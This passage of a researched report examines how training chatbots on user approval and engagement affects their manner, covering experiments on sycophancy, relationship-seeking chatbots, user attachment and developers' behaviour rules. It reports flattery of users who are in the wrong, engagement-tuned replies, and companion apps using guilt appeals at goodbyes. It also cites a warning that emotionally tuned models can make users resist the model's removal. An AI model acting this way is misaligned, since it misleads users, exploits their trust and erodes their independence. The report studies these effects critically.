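Meta ran a cleaner experiment on the same mechanism, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They added its prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction got.

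| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts in a live test | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still |

Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions trained for hearts. Han and colleagues describe the tone as "more positive and bubbly". When hearts counted for too much, the model began ending its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they end a conversation happily, so the model had presumably learned to write goodbyes that tend to get hearts.

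About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% gain adds roughly three hearts per 10,000 messages. To get them, Meta changed the tone of replies that nobody would have rated. The program that predicted hearts also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

Approval still has some value as a signal. Han and colleagues found that replies likely to earn hearts also tended to be more helpful. Their results suggest that giving approval a small weight does little harm, and that the harm grows with the weight.

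### Longer chats and more return visits

Developers have a commercial reason to want engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, but users may gain from it too. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful, which is a reasonable but limited argument.

The clearest experimental numbers come from an old paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked for Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, on novels. For each message, the model drafted four replies, and a second program picked the one most likely to keep the user engaged. The political experiments later used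 much the same method to pick persuasive replies. The best version of the Chai system made conversations up to 70% longer.

The researchers compared three definitions of an engaging reply in a 30-day test. They measured the gains against the same chatbot without the second program.

| The program picked replies so that users would | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
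| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it increased return visits twice as much as prolonging the chat did. Developers should therefore be wary of using session length to measure what users value, especially for an assistant, because someone with a question about a tax form wants a shorter chat than someone who opens a companion app.

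These are large effects for such a simple method, and each group in the 30-day test had at least 10,000 new users. But the gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have stayed, the best version would keep about 13. The paper also reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of some figures. Irvine and colleagues selected replies by what users did next and did not measure the replies' style, so they may have been warmer, more flattering or better stories.

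Meta's data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a new user's first-day feedback, the user's odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. People who already like chatbots probably give more hearts and stay longer, so these correlations don't show that earning hearts makes users stay.

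### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote that the old model had felt "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning over losing it.

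Some users missed GPT-4o for practical reasons rather than as a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 13% described depending on GPT-4o for practical purposes such as work. These people had spent time learning its quirks and building routines around it, and some found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Users' reasons for keeping the model included relationships built over long use, doubts that its replacements were adequate, and objections to how OpenAI had made its decisions.

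OpenAI responded partly by letting users adjust ChatGPT's manner. In April it had promised a choice of personalities, and by November users could select styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Later versions added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The company also faced commercial pressure. In October, Turley told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

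OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models now had better personalities and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. The 0.1% probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves, and the percentage seems to be of all users. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

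The protests are good evidence that some people valued one model's manner enough to campaign for it for months. They can't show how common the feeling was, since people who didn't care had no reason to use the hashtag. They also can't show that the model was good for those who missed it, because people can get attached to things that are bad for them, and a social media post seldom reveals whether that has happened. Experiments over weeks of use are better suited to that question. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem in itself.

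### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophantic advice is, then tested how it affects people. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The paper reports that 11 language models did so 48% more, which from its chart seems to mean percentage points, or about 87% of cases. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 quarrels posted on Reddit in which the community had judged the user to be wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

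Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral in style, and the second varied whether participants thought the reply came from a human or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how many points the sycophantic replies added or took away, on scales of about seven points.

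| Rating | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
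| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters, or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50% after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. Participants trusted the sycophantic adviser more and were readier to return to it, even though its advice made them less willing to repair the relationship. If developers train on ratings like these, they will reward advice that has this effect.

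The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are the most realistic, and the comparison there was also rather extreme. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had judged who was in the right in these real conflicts, so the second chatbot presumably condemned some users who were.

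The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't show how much of each gap came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took it as approval. For the same reason, the higher trust shows only that people prefer an adviser who takes their side to one who condemns them. They might have trusted a fair-minded adviser as much as the flatterer.

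Dan Jurafsky, who led the research, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. But knowing this in general doesn't seem to help people spot flattery when it happens. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one.

### When a charismatic speaker disagrees

The first of the three experiments is also relevant to charisma because it separated tone from content. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend without changing its verdict. The verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the friendly tone made no clear difference to either. The experiment tested only warmth, and only in a single reply about an imagined quarrel. Still, it suggests that an assistant can sound like a friend without flattering anyone, although training one to do so has proved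 harder.

Sycophancy overlaps with charisma mainly in affability. Expressing confidence in listeners is also a charismatic tactic, and it becomes flattery when the speaker has no grounds for it. But a sycophant reinforces whatever listeners already think, while a charismatic speaker may be trying to change it. For example, King accused the country he was addressing of writing a bad check, and setting high goals means asking people to do more than they are doing now.

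Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it was wrong to skip a friend's wedding after an argument. "You did nothing wrong" may well be sycophantic, but it uses no charismatic tactics. The assistant could instead say: "You were hurt. But a friendship is like a bridge, and one of you has to start the repairs. You owe your friend an apology, and you can find the words for it." This reply uses a simile, shows moral conviction, puts the user's feelings into words and expresses confidence in the user, while also telling them something unwelcome.

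Training on users' approval would probably favour the first reply. It might still produce some charismatic tactics, but users would give more thumbs-ups to the encouraging ones than to the demanding ones. A charismatic speech can also offend some listeners, and each of them would lower its approval score.

Cheng and colleagues' design could test whether charisma helps when the advice is unwelcome, though nobody seems to have used it for this. Researchers would only have to replace the friendly replies with charismatic ones. Developers would have a good reason to want charisma if people who were told they were wrong were more willing to apologise after a charismatic reply than after a plain one with the same verdict.

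## A month with relationship-seeking chatbots

The speech in Birmingham took five minutes, and the live chats about real quarrels lasted eight rounds. But people use assistants for months, long enough to get tired of a chatbot's manner or attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed about 2,000 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

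The trial tested relationship-seeking, not charisma. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides more as the chats go on, and acts as if it cares about the user. These behaviors cover much of affability but not the ability to lead, and they don't require metaphors, moral conviction or high goals.

### Adding and subtracting a trait

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity like the ones for warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2. They added or subtracted it while the model was running, to strengthen or weaken the trait:

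h′ = h + λv

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one point in the model, *v* is the steering vector, and *λ* is the dose. A dose of 1 adds the vector, a dose of −1 subtracts it, and a dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted *v* until adding it made Llama-3.1-70B more likely to give the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. They did not change the model's parameters. At the doses used in the trial, the model's scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2% to 5% of normal.

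Instructing a model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although the researchers tested this with stronger steering than participants received.

As a serious side effect, the vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic, with sycophancy rising steadily from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but people who got a friendlier chatbot almost certainly got a more sycophantic one too, so the trial's results can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

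### Five doses for four weeks

Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot throughout, at a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people per dose. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate British policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes, and on Fridays participants also answered questions about their relationship with the chatbot. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

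Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between them are less reliable.

The main results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones, which means comparing a friendly chatbot with a deliberately cold one. The gap between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one would probably be smaller.

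| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relied on the chatbot or wanted to | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
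| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

The friendly versions' advantage shrank over the month, which the averages for liking don't show. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people had grown slightly bored of the friendly chatbots and slightly fonder of the cold ones, at nearly the same rate. Preference training usually relies on first impressions, and a developer who compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold.

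People found the chatbot most appealing at a dose of 0.5 and liked it less at the full dose. The 0.5 dose also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. (Leaders with very high charisma scores also got lower ratings than moderately charismatic ones, though for reasons that hardly apply here.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may recoil when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a life. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test which behaviours put people off.

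They also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from no steering to the most appealing dose. Developers may have made their models this relationship-seeking by training on what people prefer, which would fit the trial's results, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

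### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but research on addiction has found that one can occur without the other. A gambler can strongly want to play a slot machine that stopped being fun long ago.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and the gap between the friendly and cold versions widened by roughly one point a week. Meanwhile, the friendly chatbots lost most of their advantage in how engaging people found them. People also felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the friendly versions. The early excitement of a good friendship fades too, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

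This is decent evidence that liking and wanting moved in different directions, but the effect on wanting was small. Sadness grew faster with the friendly versions, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a daily paid task. Losing the pay can't easily explain why the friendly versions caused more sadness, but it may have contributed to the general rise.

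The trial paid people to come back, so it also couldn't show whether they would have done so by choice. Its closest thing to a behavioural test was at the end, when participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or save time by finishing at once. Overall, 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest at moderate doses, but the friendly and cold versions did not differ clearly on average, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session (about 44% of people against 28%).

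The researchers then looked at how each person changed over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that roughly 25% of people using a friendly chatbot would show this pattern, compared with 21% of people using a cold one, or one extra person for every 23. The estimate was one extra person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one.

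"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the classification used only the direction of each person's trend. Someone whose sadness rose by two points while their liking fell by one would count. A larger group (45%) came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, which may be healthy.

The distinction still matters for how developers interpret engagement. OpenAI assumes that wanting follows from benefit when it argues that people return to ChatGPT because they find it useful. In this trial, people who had used the friendly versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards, although they had not found those versions more helpful. Companies can also increase use in ways that users are unlikely to appreciate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with tactics, such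 as guilt appeals, that significantly increased engagement.

Return visits can reflect a real benefit, but a developer would have to measure it separately, for example by asking users some weeks later whether the advice had worked.

### Better moods but no better health

Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, and combined the answers into two scores, emotional health and social health. Over the month, the friendly versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations compared with the cold ones (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad.

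People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations probably did no harm. Instead, the policy group seems to have improved, by 0.09 standard deviations. The paper gives a range of 0.08 to 0.25 for that estimate, which is probably a misprint, because the estimate should lie near the middle of the range. It would be surprising if debating policy were better for people than talking over their problems, and it may not be, because the groups in this last comparison were not randomised.

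Four weeks may also be too short for some effects to appear, and averages can hide large benefits or harms to a few people. But these results would not support a company's claim that a friendlier manner is good for users' mental health.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

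None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The comparison between voices is the most relevant to charisma, because the engaging voice resembles an animated voice, one of the nonverbal tactics. With about 330 people per group, the trial would usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but could miss a smaller one. So the engaging voice probably didn't change people's loneliness much in either direction or make them much more dependent.

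The trial became better known for a correlation between heavier chatbot use and worse outcomes, which held whichever version participants had. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful and pointed out that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

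MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that using voice was associated with better wellbeing when use was brief and worse wellbeing when people used it for long periods each day. This finding has the same problem, since people weren't randomly assigned to long or short use, and so it can't show that long voice conversations do damage. The paper also reports that emotional use is concentrated in a small group of heavy users, so an average could easily hide their experiences.

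Participants were also less lonely on average after the four weeks than before. But every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT helped or they would have become less lonely anyway.

### Taking advice again and again

Attachment would matter more if it made people follow bad advice. Many people follow a chatbot's advice after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had British participants talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about matters such as their health, and 75% later reported following its advice. The rate was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Following the advice did not improve participants' wellbeing. Much of the advice may have been sensible, so following it doesn't by itself show overreliance.

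In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested overreliance more directly. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information. With all three, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, thought it more competent, and became more willing to act on its suggestions.

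After the last session, participants had to list unusual uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The chatbot suggested some that were impossible. People who had used the personalised versions accepted about as many of these as people who had used the other versions. The researchers ran this task only once and had no comparison group without conversations, so they can't tell whether five days of growing closeness made anyone less careful. But the result does suggest that personalising a chatbot doesn't make users much more likely to accept its impossible suggestions.

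There is also some evidence that people can learn to distrust a bad adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that reliance on a model's advice was 83% on the first trial of one experiment. Participants who then learned the correct answers relied less on models that had been unreliable. Without that feedback, participants still changed their minds in response to the models in 89% of the final trials when they had been unsure, and in 44% when they had been confident.

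So an assistant's track record protects users only when they learn how its advice turned out. Someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice may never know whether ending it was a mistake.

The longest of the 2026 trials on advice varied the chatbot's agreement with users instead of its manner. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. All three versions had the same instructions about tone.

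Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version made people feel more understood and more willing to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated.

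These effects are small, but they came from agreement alone, with the tone held steady. The steering vector also included sycophancy, so some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues found may have come from the chatbot taking people's side rather than from its jokes or show of affection. Over time, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot but less understood by the relationship-seeking ones. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it's hard to say why.

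### Chatbots and loneliness

Talking to an AI companion does seem to relieve loneliness temporarily, particularly when people feel heard, according to experiments cited in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). The paper also cites structured mental health programmes that reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing, with larger benefits for people who were lonelier or had less support. Those programmes are quite different from a general assistant with a pleasant manner.

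The benefit looks weaker over weeks. A trial at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another student they didn't know, chat with a supportive chatbot, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only texting the other student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal friend. But new students are surrounded by possible friends, and a chatbot might do more for someone who is housebound.

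Longer use may cause harms that short trials miss. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. But the study was observational, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already losing touch with their friends.

The evidence so far also suggests that chatbots are not unusually addictive for most people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

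### From relationship-seeking to charisma

None of these trials used the verbal tactics of charisma, so nobody knows whether a charismatic assistant would lose its appeal as a friendly one does. Its appeal might fade faster, since a user who has read a rousing reply every day for a month may start skipping to the practical part. High goals could stay appealing if the user keeps reaching them, or they could start to feel like nagging.

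Charisma could also affect dependence differently. A relationship-seeking chatbot draws attention to the relationship, whereas a charismatic speaker usually wants listeners to do something else, such as stuff envelopes. A charismatic assistant that got a student to study might give the student less reason to chat.

Each week, Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss a moral dilemma with the chatbot and talk about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The team is reporting those results separately. They should show whether a chatbot has more influence over people who are attached to it, though they will still concern relationship-seeking rather than charisma.

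Researchers could test charisma fairly easily with the same method. They could build a steering vector from pairs of replies like the two about the statistics exam, which give the same study plan in different manners. They would have to check that the vector didn't also increase sycophancy or unfounded confidence. Then they could assign each student a plain, friendly or charismatic tutor for a term, plant a few errors in the tutor's explanations, and record how much the students studied, how many errors they caught and how they did on the exam.

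## Developers' rules and the arguments behind them

Nobody has tested a charismatic tutor on students for a term, but developers already have to choose a manner for their assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document describing how they want their models to behave, which they use in training. Neither company seems to have a rule about charisma itself, but their rules on engagement, flattery and persuasion cover much of what a charismatic assistant would do.

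### Engaging like a friend

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that Claude should engage people only as "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" would. They explain that people return to such friends because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. This is close to the distinction between liking and wanting. By this standard, frequent return visits alone would not show that an assistant was doing well.

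They treat reliance in much the same way. It is acceptable if the person would "endorse on reflection" relying on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to get better at programming might not endorse having Claude write it for them. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

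The comparison with a friend is more about motives and results than manner, so it leaves room for a good deal of charisma. A friend who has watched you prepare for an exam can tell you that you will pass, and a good friend sometimes appeals to your conscience. But that friend knows you, and you know how their earlier advice turned out. In a first conversation, an assistant doesn't know the user, and the user hasn't yet seen how its advice turns out.

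Askell and colleagues also want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is a weaker standard because flattery can meet it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering adviser higher even though its advice made them less willing to repair a relationship. The constitution lists flattery among the things people see as corrosive, so Askell and colleagues presumably mean feeling better off for a good reason. A company that measured the feeling with a rating would have trouble telling whether it came from flattery or from real help.

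The constitution has more specific tests for manipulation. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass the person's reasoning. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing or that the person would be upset to find out about.

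These tests can give different results for the same speech. In Birmingham, the sick children were real and the letters were meant to raise money for them, so the emotional appeal was relevant and broadly accurate, although calling a letter a "ticket for a child to attend Christmas" was a slight exaggeration. It is harder to say whether the speech passes the disclosure test. Some workers would probably have minded hearing that researchers had written it to see whether it would get them to prepare more envelopes for the same pay. Others might not have minded, since they knew the agency wanted the letters done.

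### From "be warm" to the user's preference

OpenAI has revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, several times since May 2024. In early 2025, the default style was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the company as wanting a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule against sycophancy as user-level, meaning users could explicitly switch it off.

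The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses examples to show how the company wanted to limit warmth. When a user feels lonely, the assistant should offer to talk, but it should not call the user special or say it wishes it could hold them. When a user asks, "Should I break up with him?", it should help them think, because a plain yes would make the decision for them. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, it should give the advantages and drawbacks of both. OpenAI rejects a reply that presents adoption as the more ethical choice, because an overly moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons to prefer a breeder. That reply gives a moral judgment the user didn't ask for, which comes close to moral conviction, one of the nine verbal tactics.

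OpenAI does want the assistant to try to persuade users who ask it to. If a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my mind", OpenAI counts a polite refusal as a violation. But the assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts.

OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compared it with the previous version and found that the items "be warm" and "love humanity" no longer appeared in the main sections. OpenAI now deliberately leaves most details of style and personality to users' preferences.

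The new text is firmer against seeking approval. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI criticises any model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. OpenAI says the model should point out consequences the user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

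日本時事新聞 describes a new principle on reliance, about strengthening users' own ability to understand, judge and act. If someone asks for a finished piece of work but has said they want to learn the skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose. It should not respond to a request for help with an unwanted lecture. The model should encourage contact with other people when that fits the user's goals, and it should not replace those relationships.

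One of OpenAI's examples is a good test of how far an assistant may push a user. A user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both simply placing the order and refusing outright as mistakes. It wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little. A charismatic assistant might instead give a short, stirring talk about keeping promises to oneself. This would hardly be manipulation, since the user asked for help resisting, but it would put more pressure on them than OpenAI's question.

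Mowshowitz sees the new version as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects to dropping "kindness" and "love humanity" as if they were points of style. The objection has some merit, since an assistant that cares about people and one that merely sounds caring may behave differently when a user wants bad news softened. For charisma, though, what OpenAI means by users' preferences matters more. If a user picks a style in the settings, the preference is clear. If OpenAI infers it from ratings, leaving style out of the rulebook could mean that style is again determined by the kind of training that helped to produce the April 2025 update. The passage on immediate approval counts against relying on such training. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

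Both companies largely set their own boundaries here. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance for developers who write such documents.

### Giving reasons and exploiting weaknesses

The companies' rules depend on a distinction between persuading people and manipulating them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues drew this distinction for language models in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They call an AI rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative if it takes advantage of biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information.

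They also distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process. Suppose an assistant gets a student to revise by inventing a statistic about how many people pass after a second attempt. The outcome may be excellent, but the student relied on a false claim and might otherwise have chosen differently. A developer who counted only hours of revision would miss that harm.

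Most charismatic tactics don't fit either half of the distinction well. A metaphor isn't evidence, but it need not exploit a bias, and a fitting one can help someone follow a sound argument. Expressing moral conviction can remind people of a reason they already accept or make them feel too guilty to think about it. Anthropic's requirement that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant is more useful here, because a developer can apply it to a single sentence. For example, "You can get there" is accurate if the student's practice papers support it. Otherwise, it is a guess.

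If users take a charismatic assistant's lively phrasing as a sign of competence, they are using a mental shortcut, even if every sentence is true. Whether the developer is exploiting that shortcut depends partly on why it trained the assistant to write that way. A company that adds metaphors because trusting users buy more is much closer to manipulation than one that adds them to make explanations clearer. The second company may still benefit from the extra trust, and the two assistants could write identical replies.

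### A high bar in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers only systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. This must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A system is covered if it has this effect or if its makers intended it to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

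A charismatic study assistant would fall far short of this threshold, because a student who revised for an extra hour would not suffer significant harm, even if the assistant's encouragement were unfounded. The chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity come closer, since they made up their data and stories, but losing a few euros is still a small harm. An assistant that sold risky investments with false confidence, and cost people their savings, might well meet the threshold.

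A second ban covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. So the law covers severe cases and leaves ordinary ones to developers, including most of what a charismatic assistant might do wrong, such as making millions of people slightly less likely to check an answer.

### Advice that nobody follows

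Unless a source is named, the arguments and replies from here on are this text's own.

A student can know how to revise and still not do it. If charisma gets more people to act on good advice, an assistant without it is less useful than it could be, however accurate it is. Schuller and colleagues similarly suggested that charismatic machines could encourage patients to face things that make them anxious.

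The best reply is that charisma would also get more people to act on bad advice. How much this matters depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 people, correctly in 900 cases and wrongly in 100, and that charisma raises the share who follow the advice from 60% to 70% in both groups. Another 90 people then follow good advice and another 10 follow bad advice. More generally, charisma is worth having if

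p × b > (1 − p) × h

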